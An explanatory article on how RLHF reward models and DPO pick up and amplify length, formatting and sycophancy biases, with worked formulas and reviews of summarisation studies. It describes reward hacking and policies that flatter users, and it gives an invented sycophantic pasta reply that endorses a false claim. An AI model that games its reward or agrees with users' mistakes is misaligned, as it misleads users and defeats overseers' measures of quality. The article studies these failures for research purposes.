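# Sycophancy, Length Bias and Formatting Bias in Reward Models Trained on Human Preferences

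## How human comparisons become a reward model and a trained policy

A reward model is a language model adapted to take a question and an answer and output a single number for how good the answer is. Developers train it on choices that people made between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train a second language model, such as the one behind a chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward models tend to favour answers that are longer (length bias), look more polished on the screen (formatting bias), or agree with what the user already believes (sycophancy), even when the content is no better.

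*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places RLHF between an earlier training stage, in which the model imitates example answers, and a newer one, in which it trains on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. The reward model belongs to the middle stage, where there are no known correct answers to check against, so human preferences are used instead.

### From two answers to one score

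Training starts with a model that has only learned to continue text. When Lambert gives such a model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies the name and then continues with fragments of web pages. In the next step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example questions with good answers until it replies the way an assistant would. Writing these answers is slow and expensive, and for qualities like tone or tact there is no single right text to imitate. In their statistical survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

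Developers show raters pairs of answers and ask which is better, fit a reward model to the choices, then train the language model to score well on it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied these three steps, which are still the standard recipe, to summaries of Reddit posts. Developers can repeat the steps with new answers from the improved model. Some also ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer, for example on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training.

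Liu and colleagues give an example comparison from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on the answers of many models. The question put to the model is whether it knows who the South African president is. One answer is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The rater chose the second answer, and the training data contain the question, both answers and that choice.

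To turn choices into scores, one needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It supposes that every item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one item beating another is its share of the two strengths combined. With the strengths written as exponentials of a score $r$, the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for the prompt $x$ is

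$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the gap is 1, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score of 4.2 has no meaning by itself. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

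Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices in the data become as probable as possible. For each pair, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger. The loss does not measure whether the chosen answer was any good. Lambert stresses that "chosen" means better than the alternative in the pair, and that both answers may be wrong.

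Developers usually take the SFT model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs one number. The network turns a question and its answer into a long list of numbers (4,096 in a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters), and in the simplest case the score is a weighted sum of that list. Liu and colleagues show that fitting the reward model then amounts to ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' lists. No entry in the list is labeled "correctness" or "length". Anything the list captures about a text, including its length and layout, can help predict which answer people chose.

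### From a score to a policy

The language model in training is called the policy. In the reinforcement learning step it writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores each finished answer, and an algorithm (most often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this would push the policy towards whatever text the reward model happens to score highest, however strange. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as, usually the SFT model, here written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

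$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single answer, the penalty is $\beta \log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the starting model loses 0.23 points. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing into one way of answering and keeps its answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The penalty does not target specific errors in the reward model's score, so a policy can become wordier with only a moderate penalty if the starting model sometimes produced wordy answers.

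Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model without any further training. The system draws N answers to the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest. With N at 16, fifteen answers go in the bin. The policy itself stays as it was, which makes best-of-N a convenient way to see what a reward model favours. (If developers then fine-tune the policy on the winning answers, the method is called rejection sampling.)

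Direct preference optimisation (DPO) goes the other way and dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective above, whose best policy has a known form: the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. One can solve that expression for the reward:

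$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that one can apply to the policy directly:

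$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the policy currently ranks the pair wrongly. The policy acts as its own reward model, so no separate reward model is needed. But training still relies on the same human choices, and a bias in them towards long or agreeable answers can pass directly into the policy.

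### Three biases in one example

Suppose a user writes, "I'm cooking pasta at 3,000 metres. Water boils at 100 °C everywhere, so ten minutes should do, same as at home?" The user is wrong, because water boils at a lower temperature where the air is thinner. Here are four invented replies.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | No. At 3,000 metres water boils at about 90 °C, so the pasta will need more than ten minutes. Taste it before you drain it. |
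| Padded | When cooking pasta, it is worth thinking about the temperature of the water, because the temperature of the water affects the cooking time. At 3,000 metres water does not boil at 100 °C but at a lower temperature, which is about 90 °C. Since the water is cooler, the pasta will need more time than it needs at home, that is, more than ten minutes. For this reason, taste the pasta before you drain it. |
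| Heavily formatted | **Pasta at 3,000 metres** 🍝 • **Boiling point:** about 90 °C, not 100 °C • **Cooking time:** more than ten minutes ⏱️ • **Tip:** taste before you drain (each point on a line of its own) |
| Flattering | Yes, exactly, you clearly know your way around a kitchen! Water boils at 100 °C, so ten minutes will do. Taste it before you drain it. |

Length bias, also called verbosity bias, means scoring longer answers higher than their content warrants. The padded reply is fifty words longer than the plain one but tells the cook nothing more. Formatting bias means scoring an answer higher for lists, bold text, headings, links or emojis than their value to the reader warrants. Sycophancy is agreement or flattery when the situation calls for correction or qualification. A reward model is sycophantic to the extent that it scores such answers too highly.

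A feature counts as a bias when it changes the score while the quality of the content stays the same. Suppose a reward model adds 0.02 points per word to a score that otherwise tracks quality. A reply padded with 50 extra words then scores a full point higher than the plain version. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model gives the padded reply a 73% chance of winning a comparison that should be even, or that it should lose because it takes longer to read. Two answers that differ in one feature, with content kept as equal as possible, form a matched pair. Without such a pair, it is hard to tell a bias from a sound judgement, since a longer answer often does contain more. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) allow for this in *A Long Way to Go* when they call length a possibly legitimate feature, and the line between bias and sound judgement remains in dispute.

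Sycophancy fits the definition less neatly because the flattering reply is worse than the plain one, not equal to it, so a fair reward model should score it clearly lower. One way to find out how much lower is to keep the answers fixed and change the question. Suppose a user asks how long to cook pasta at 3,000 metres. "Ten minutes will do" is just as wrong when the user asks neutrally as when the user first states a mistaken belief about boiling water. If the correct answer's lead over the wrong one shrinks once the user states that belief, the decrease is the reward for agreement. The comparison has to be between leads because scores for two different prompts have no common zero. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged.

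### Why a choice does not show its reason

In the South African pair, the winning answer was correct, but it was also longer, used full sentences, and ended on a cautious note. Any of these could have influenced the rater. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) explains that raters weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, but the model receives only one signal about which answer won. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) notes that a choice between two options conveys at most one bit of information. It gives the example of a rater who always sees a large red box beside a small blue one and always picks the large red one. However many times this happens, the choices can't show whether the rater prefers the color or the size.

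The same thing happens in the regression. Suppose a score gives $a$ points for being correct and $b$ points for every fifty words, and each chosen answer in the data is both correct and fifty words longer than its incorrect rival. The gap is then $a + b$ in every pair. A model with $a = 2$ and $b = 0$ rewards only correctness, and a model with $a = 0$ and $b = 2$ rewards only length, but both assign an 88% probability to every choice in the data, so their losses are identical. If a short correct answer is then compared with a wrong one that is fifty words longer, the first model gives the correct answer an 88% probability of being preferred, and the second gives it 12%.

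Real data are rarely this lopsided, and pairs in which the shorter answer won help separate the two weights. But a dataset contains only the pairs that raters saw. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes this as the basic problem of causal inference, because we see which answer a rater chose but not which one the same rater would have chosen if the longer answer had been shortened first. The usual check, accuracy on held-out comparisons, doesn't expose the fault either, since those comparisons normally share the same coincidences. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward predicts held-out preferences well but still leads to poor behaviour once a policy trains on it.

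The rater may also have preferred the padded answer because it looked thorough, or the flattering one because it was pleasant to read. In that case the reward model has learned the rater's preference correctly, and more data of the same kind would only reinforce that preference. Lambert traces sycophancy in preference data to habits that lie outside the criteria developers think to give raters. He also asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the answers, a question he credits to the researcher John Schulman. For example, a cook who believes that water boils at 100 °C at every altitude is unlikely to mark down an answer that agrees.

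A bias in the reward score does limited damage until someone uses the score to train a policy or select replies. The result can then be reward hacking, which is raising the score without raising the quality it was meant to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use a narrower definition that requires true quality to fall as the score rises. The flattering pasta reply would meet both definitions if the reward model scored it above the plain one, while the padded reply meets the narrower one only if the reader's wasted time counts as a loss of quality. Wang and colleagues class wordiness, sycophancy and formatting tricks together as exploits of surface features, which a policy can produce more easily than better reasoning. This is one reason training can enlarge a preference that was slight in the original human choices.

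## How training enlarges a small preference for style

Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers that differ in length and pick the longer one 60% of the time. A policy trained on those choices in the standard way can end up writing the longer version 98% of the time. The preference grows in two steps, first when developers fit the reward model and then when they train the policy against it.

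### From 60% of choices to 98% of answers

In the first step the reward model has to reproduce the 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this fixes the gap between the two scores:

$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41.$$

At this stage, the reward model predicts the raters' preferences as well as any model could, and it scores the long version 0.41 points higher.

The second step maximises the score minus the KL penalty. At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain, so $r(x,y) - \beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the exponential form that DPO also starts from:

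$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The odds that the trained model writes the long version rather than the short one are therefore the starting odds times $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, or $1.5^{1/\beta}$. If the starting model wrote both versions equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model chooses the long version about 98% of the time.

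If the policy starts out writing long and short answers equally often and $\beta$ is 1, it would end up writing the long version 60% of the time, matching the raters' preference. Any smaller $\beta$ exaggerates that preference. The table gives the share of long answers at the optimum for the same starting point.

| Raters pick the longer answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
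| 52% of the time | 52% | 54% | 60% | 69% | 83% |
| 55% of the time | 55% | 60% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% of the time | 60% | 69% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies. Accuracy on held-out comparisons depends only on the ranking, so it can't reveal this difference.

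When $\beta$ is 0.1, the KL penalty is too small to prevent this lopsided result. The starting model writes the long version half the time, so always writing it adds at most $\ln 2$, about 0.69, to the divergence. This increases the penalty by at most 0.07 points, while the average score rises by 0.20 points.

Best-of-N sampling produces nearly the same result without any training. With four draws from the same starting model, the system returns a short answer only if all four are short, which happens one time in sixteen, so about 94% of replies are long. With best-of-N, the size of the score gap doesn't matter. If raters had picked the longer answer only 50.1% of the time, a reward model that fit their preferences exactly would still score it higher, and best-of-4 would still return a long answer 94% of the time.

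Better content can cancel the effect. If the short answer's content is better by 0.41 points, the two answers score the same and the policy again writes each half the time, whatever the value of $\beta$. With a lead of that size, 60% of raters would prefer the short answer if both were the same length. If only 55% would, the lead is 0.20 points. The long answer then still scores 0.20 points more overall, and at a $\beta$ of 0.1 the policy writes the worse answer 89% of the time. The damage is greatest where raters see little difference in quality, either because there is little or because they can't judge it.

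This calculation assumes enough data to measure the gap exactly, a training run that reaches the optimum, and a starting model that writes the long and short versions equally often. A real run may stop before the optimum, and if the starting model writes the long version only 1% of the time, the same training raises that to 37%. The example is also too mild in some ways, because it allows only two lengths. A real policy can keep adding words, and a reward model that has learned to raise the score for each extra word may keep doing so far beyond any length that raters saw.

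### Why length and layout change first

The exponential form multiplies the starting model's probabilities, which helps explain why training changes surface features more easily than it improves reasoning. Suppose the starting model answers a hard question correctly once in 10,000 attempts, and correctness raises the reward by the same 0.41 points as length did. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the share of correct answers rises to about 0.6%, whereas the share of long answers rose from 50% to 98%. A 0.92-point advantage would in theory raise the share of correct answers to about half. In practice, the policy learns from the answers it writes during training, and it may go a long time without writing a correct one, but it can add a heading or a second paragraph on any prompt, even one it can't answer correctly.

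*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports evidence from a related method, in which the reward comes from a written list of criteria. Once policies began to exploit a surface pattern, its frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 training steps in almost every run. The exception was a strict format on one dataset. The researchers asked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, for each pattern 300 times, and it was much worse at producing this format than the others. So whether a feature is superficial is only a rough guide to what a policy will exploit first, and how easily the model can produce the feature seems to matter more.

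### Early measurements of over-optimisation

Researchers knew before 2022 that a policy could raise its reward score while its answers got worse, but measuring this with human judges throughout a training run was too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

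The gold score first rose and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ for constants fitted to each setting, the curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

For best-of-N, the gold score therefore peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at $d = a/b$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, then found that its predictions held for N up to 60,000.

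Larger proxy models went wrong more slowly, and more training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the experiments varied the amount of data but yielded no explicit law for it. In this set-up, the KL penalty worked like stopping the run early, and it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

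They use answer length to explain the fall in the gold model's score. If longer answers are always better in the data, a proxy may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will then keep lengthening its answers past the point where extra length helps. They report that, in other experiments with the same kind of instruction data, policies wrote very long answers where short ones would have been preferable. But the experiments define true quality as the gold model's score, so these curves can't show a bias that the raters themselves hold. In the 60/40 example, the preference for length comes from people, and a gold model trained on their choices would score the longer answers higher.

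A common remedy is to refit the reward model on fresh answers as the policy changes. The same distinction limits this remedy, because refitting only corrects a score that has drifted away from the human data. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into $k$ rounds of refitting raises the final gold score by $b\,d\ln k$, under simplifying assumptions. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) found a large benefit with a reward learned from human-written examples. Average answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens when the learned reward stayed fixed, but only from 553 to 648 when the researchers kept refitting it.

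### When training increases sycophancy

The same reasoning applies to agreement, with the complication that agreeing replies vary a great deal among themselves. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a policy more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's replies that agree with the user. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those replies, $m_0$ the same average over the replies that correct the user, and $Z$ the average over all of them. (The paper defines $\beta$ the other way up, so that a larger value means stronger optimisation.) At the optimum, the share of agreeing replies changes by

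$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, training has little to amplify when the starting model almost always corrects a given mistake. Best-of-N follows a similar rule, but it weights each reply according to its rank among the starting model's replies rather than its score.

Under weak optimisation the condition becomes simpler, and agreement grows if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap to the raters. It equals the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply, averaged over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply.

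The average difference in score is not the same as how often agreement wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies to the mistaken cook beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so crude that it loses 99% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the mean log-odds are −0.09, so agreeing replies score slightly lower on average. With a $\beta$ above about 10, training would make agreement rarer. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the crude replies almost disappear, the other agreeing replies become much more common, and agreement rises from 50% to 98%. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which weak optimisation favours agreement and strong optimisation favours a few corrections with very high scores. Average scores reliably predict whether agreement will increase only when optimisation is weak.

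The proofs assume unlimited comparison data, a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. The link between raters' bias and average scores also requires that the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula. When they don't, the link holds only if the bias is large enough relative to the error in the fit.

The researchers tested how often real reward models meet the condition, using factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or an "are you sure?". For each prompt they generated 64 replies under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored them with three open reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30 to 40% of prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. The researchers did not control for tone or length,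 which the instructions may also have changed, so some of the measured gap could reflect a preference for an encouraging style.

They then applied best-of-N to a separate SFT model. As N grew, the share of sycophantic replies rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. This is good evidence that the sign of the score gap predicts the direction of the change. A version of the same model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT version, but that is a single pair of models. The theory doesn't imply that preference training always increases sycophancy, because the total effect depends on the mix of prompts and the size of the score gap on each.

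Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it, which is $\beta\ln(m_1/m_0)$ when that is positive. They did not train a model with this penalty, and applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. They conjecture that reward models are more sycophantic when people judge the answers to their own prompts.

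### The same weakness in DPO

DPO gives the same 98%. If raters choose the long version 60% of the time, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards of the two versions, $\beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$, differ by 0.41. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the log-ratios then differ by 4.1, which again multiplies the odds of the long version by 58.

Park, Ermon and colleagues tested this in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), using Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The preferred answers averaged only 8% longer than the rejected ones in the summaries and 5% longer in the dialogues. After DPO training, the open model Pythia 2.8B wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers, as the formula predicts. In the dialogue runs, most of this growth came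 within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, after which only length and distance from the starting model kept increasing.

Park and colleagues then found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the human comparisons, but that length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on answers the trained policy had written. A developer who checked for length bias only on the original data would have found almost none.

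Their correction subtracts $\alpha$ points per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. Carrying this through the DPO derivation gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_c| - |y_r|\big)\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. When the chosen answer is the longer one, the new term accounts for part of the choice and the policy has less to learn from it. When the shorter answer won, the policy learns more. If the long version in the 60/40 example has 50 extra tokens, an $\alpha$ of 0.008 explains the raters' whole preference and leaves the policy where it started. Park and colleagues used values of up to 0.01 in their main dialogue experiments.

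The extra term brought answer lengths back close to those of the SFT model. At the same $\beta$, win rates against the preferred answers in the data barely changed. Compared with standard DPO runs that produced equally long answers, the corrected runs won more often, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. The equal-length comparison is more informative because GPT-4, the judge, favours long answers. However, the results come from one model size and one automatic judge, and length still explained a large share of the implicit reward on the policy's own answers in the corrected runs.

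Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes on the Reddit summaries with DPO and two related methods. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the starting model, much as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Adding the length term to DPO did not prevent the fall. Length explained more of the implicit reward in the smallest model and when the policy stayed close to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has little capacity or is kept close to its starting point. If so, a stricter KL penalty could reduce the total change in the policy but make length a larger share of it.

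DPO has a further problem with length that doesn't come from the raters. The log-ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so if training makes every token 2% more likely, a 200-token answer gains twice as much implicit reward as a 100-token one. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) tries to fix this by either averaging over the tokens or counting only as many tokens from the longer answer as the shorter one has. Developers still use averaging, as in the technical report *Limite 1B* (2026). Averaging removes the arithmetical advantage of long answers, but if raters chose the longer answer 60% of the time, the loss is still lowest when that answer's implicit reward is 0.41 higher.

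Averaging does not correct for layout either. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) used a length-normalised loss and then examined style features such as bold text and heading marks in two sets of answer pairs. A simple classifier that saw only these features scored 83% on one set and 100% on the other at telling the two kinds of answer apart, where guessing would score 50%. A policy trained on the second set could therefore learn to satisfy every comparison from layout alone, but the researchers did not test whether removing these features would change the trained model.

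## Length in summarisation

The 2020 study of Reddit summaries by Stiennon and colleagues is the first detailed record of length bias at every stage, from the raters' choices to the finished policy. The raters only mildly preferred longer summaries, but the trained policies wrote summaries close to the maximum length allowed.

### Reddit posts and a 48-token limit

People who write long posts on Reddit often add a one- or two-sentence summary, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". The researchers kept 123,169 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The models' task was to write the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens. Raters made 64,832 comparisons, which the researchers used to train reward models and policies with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

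The filter was meant to limit the effect of length on quality. It also ensured that the human and machine summaries overlapped enough in length to be compared fairly later, since the trained policies wrote near the upper limit. The researchers had also noticed that summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor. As a check, they scored the discarded summaries with their reward model, and the scores were more than 0.5 points lower on average. That check is partly circular if most of the discarded summaries were short, because the reward model favoured length.

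Given two summaries from the same 6.7B supervised model, raters chose the longer one 57% of the time, and the 6.7B reward model did so 60% of the time. With summaries from the 1.3B supervised model, both figures were 54%. The raters' instructions may have contributed to this preference, because they listed six qualities roughly in order of weight and put conciseness fifth, after essence, clarity, accuracy and purpose.

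OpenAI reported that its raters tended to prefer longer summaries and that the policies converged on the longest length allowed. The result is similar by the arithmetic of the 60/40 example: with a 57% preference and a $\beta$ of 0.05, the value used for the main policies, the policy would choose the long version more than 99% of the time. The comparison is loose because the longer summaries in these pairs also differed in content.

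### The adjustment for length

Raters preferred the 1.3B policy's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. For the 6.7B policy, the rate was about 70%. Because the trained policies also wrote longer summaries, Stiennon and colleagues estimated the preference rates at equal length.

They fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons, using only the identity of the two sources and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. With $q$ for the strength of each source, $\ell$ for the length of its summary and $\gamma$ for the weight on length, one can write the model as

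$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(q_A - q_B + \gamma \ln\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right).$$

After fitting it, the researchers set the log ratio to zero, as if both summaries were equally long, and read off the predicted preference.

Controlling for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the 6.7B policy's summaries over the references by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. In log-odds, the regression's additive scale, the policy's lead fell from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounted for about a quarter of it. Length accounted for about a third of the same policy's lead over the supervised model. The researchers also plotted quality against length, and the 6.7B policy beat the supervised model at every length, which makes it hard to attribute the whole improvement to longer summaries.

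### Coverage or bias

Within a token limit, a longer summary can be a better one. The study's example is a post by a nervous man about to go on his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach. The human reference has 21 words and mentions neither the bicycle nor that this is his first date ever. The 6.7B policy's summary has 28 words and includes both details and his nerves, though one of the words is "Thanks!". Raters who scored summaries on separate qualities gave the trained policies higher marks on all of them, particularly on coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary includes. Coverage also correlated closely with the overall score. Ten more words take little time to read, so there is good reason for a policy to use the full length allowed by a hard limit.

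The adjustment can't separate the benefit of better coverage from a bias toward length. If longer summaries always contain proportionally more facts, a rater who counts words and a rater who counts facts make the same choices, so the adjusted figure is 65% for both, even though the correction removes real quality in the second case and only a bias in the first. The 65% is therefore an estimate of how often raters would prefer the policy at equal length, and the 5 points removed by the adjustment are some mixture of better coverage and a preference for length.

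A side experiment on news articles shows how badly the two can blur. Raters scored summaries from 1 to 7, and the first three sentences of an article averaged 6.23, against 5.54 for the human-written reference. The three sentences were about 50% longer. A regression predicted that they would have scored 5.68 at the references' length, which puts 0.55 of the 0.69-point gap down to length. But the researchers also looked at individual judgements. In 20 of 143 cases the three opening sentences had won by at least 3 points, and leaving those cases out would have raised the references' relative score by about 0.5. In 13 of the 20, the reference omitted a key point of the article, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article at all. So most of the gap came from cases with a good explanation in the content, even though the regression assigns most of it to length. (Removing one side's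 worst defeats will always flatter it, but the references won by a similar margin in only 7 cases.)

The adjustment also uses the same weight for length for every source of summaries. In the news experiment, the rating gained per 100 extra characters ranged from 0.14 for the references to 1.28 for the 1.3B policy. Giving each source a single strength may also be too simple. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers. When two versions of the same model were compared, the log-odds of one beating the other were 1.37 times what single scores predict. A policy and the supervised model it started from are similarly related, so the 2020 regression may misjudge the gap between them.

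Matched pairs would give stronger evidence, but they are hard to make for summaries because extra words in a summary either add content or repeat it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses maths questions to test for length bias because their answers can be shortened or lengthened and still be correct.

### Edits that shorten and edits that lengthen

The closest the 2020 study came to matched pairs was asking raters to improve existing summaries with small changes. Different raters then compared the versions without knowing which was edited. The reward models scored the same pairs. The table shows how often each preferred the improved version, as reported in the study's appendix.

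| Effect of the edit | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the summary shorter | 63.6% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Made the summary longer | 86.8% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| All edits | 81.2% | 83.7% | 85.6% |

The main text gives slightly different figures for the shortening edits, 62.6% for the 6.7B reward model and 76.4% for raters. By either set of figures, the reward model was 10 to 14 points less accurate than people when an improvement removed words, and it matched them when an improvement added words. A generally inaccurate model would have done worse than people on both kinds of edit.

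This is better evidence of a bias in the reward model than the adjusted win rate, because the raters saw the same edits and could weigh any loss of coverage. Raters also approved of shortening edits 12 points less often than lengthening ones, but it is unclear from the experiment whether they were biased or the cuts were less of an improvement. The averages imply that only about a quarter of the edits made summaries shorter, so a developer who looked only at the overall 83.7% would have missed most of the problem.

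Two cruder tests gave mixed results. The 1.3B reward model preferred a post's title to the same title repeated twice 85% of the time, but the 6.7B model did so only 58% of the time. The researchers also added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody was asking for advice. The smaller model preferred the padded version about two times in three, and the larger one did so about one time in four. This preference may have little to do with length, because about two thirds of the posts in the dataset were about relationships, where a closing request for advice often belongs in the summary.

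### When more optimisation made the summaries worse

Stiennon and colleagues also trained a series of policies against an earlier 1.3B reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and had people compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, human preference for them fell while the reward model kept predicting gains, and eventually summaries with higher scores were worse. OpenAI reported that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of human-written summaries.

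The worst summaries came from a policy at a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point, compared with 14 to 18 for the study's final policies. For a post by a 28-year-old who wants to learn gymnastics, the reference summary is 17 words long, while the over-optimised one is 34 and begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest". The same misspelled phrases appear in the policy's summaries of unrelated posts. The researchers describe these summaries as long and of low quality, though still roughly on topic. Length was one of several problems, so the experiment shows that the reward model had exploitable errors, but not how much of the decline in quality came from its bias towards length.

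The researchers found the same rise and fall when they used best-of-N to optimise ROUGE, an older automatic measure of the overlap between a summary and a human reference. Quality peaked earlier and at a lower level than with the reward models. Learning from human choices still worked better, despite the length bias.

### Summaries since 2020

The effect in later work is mostly in the same direction as in the 2020 result, but its size varies widely and is close to zero in some settings.

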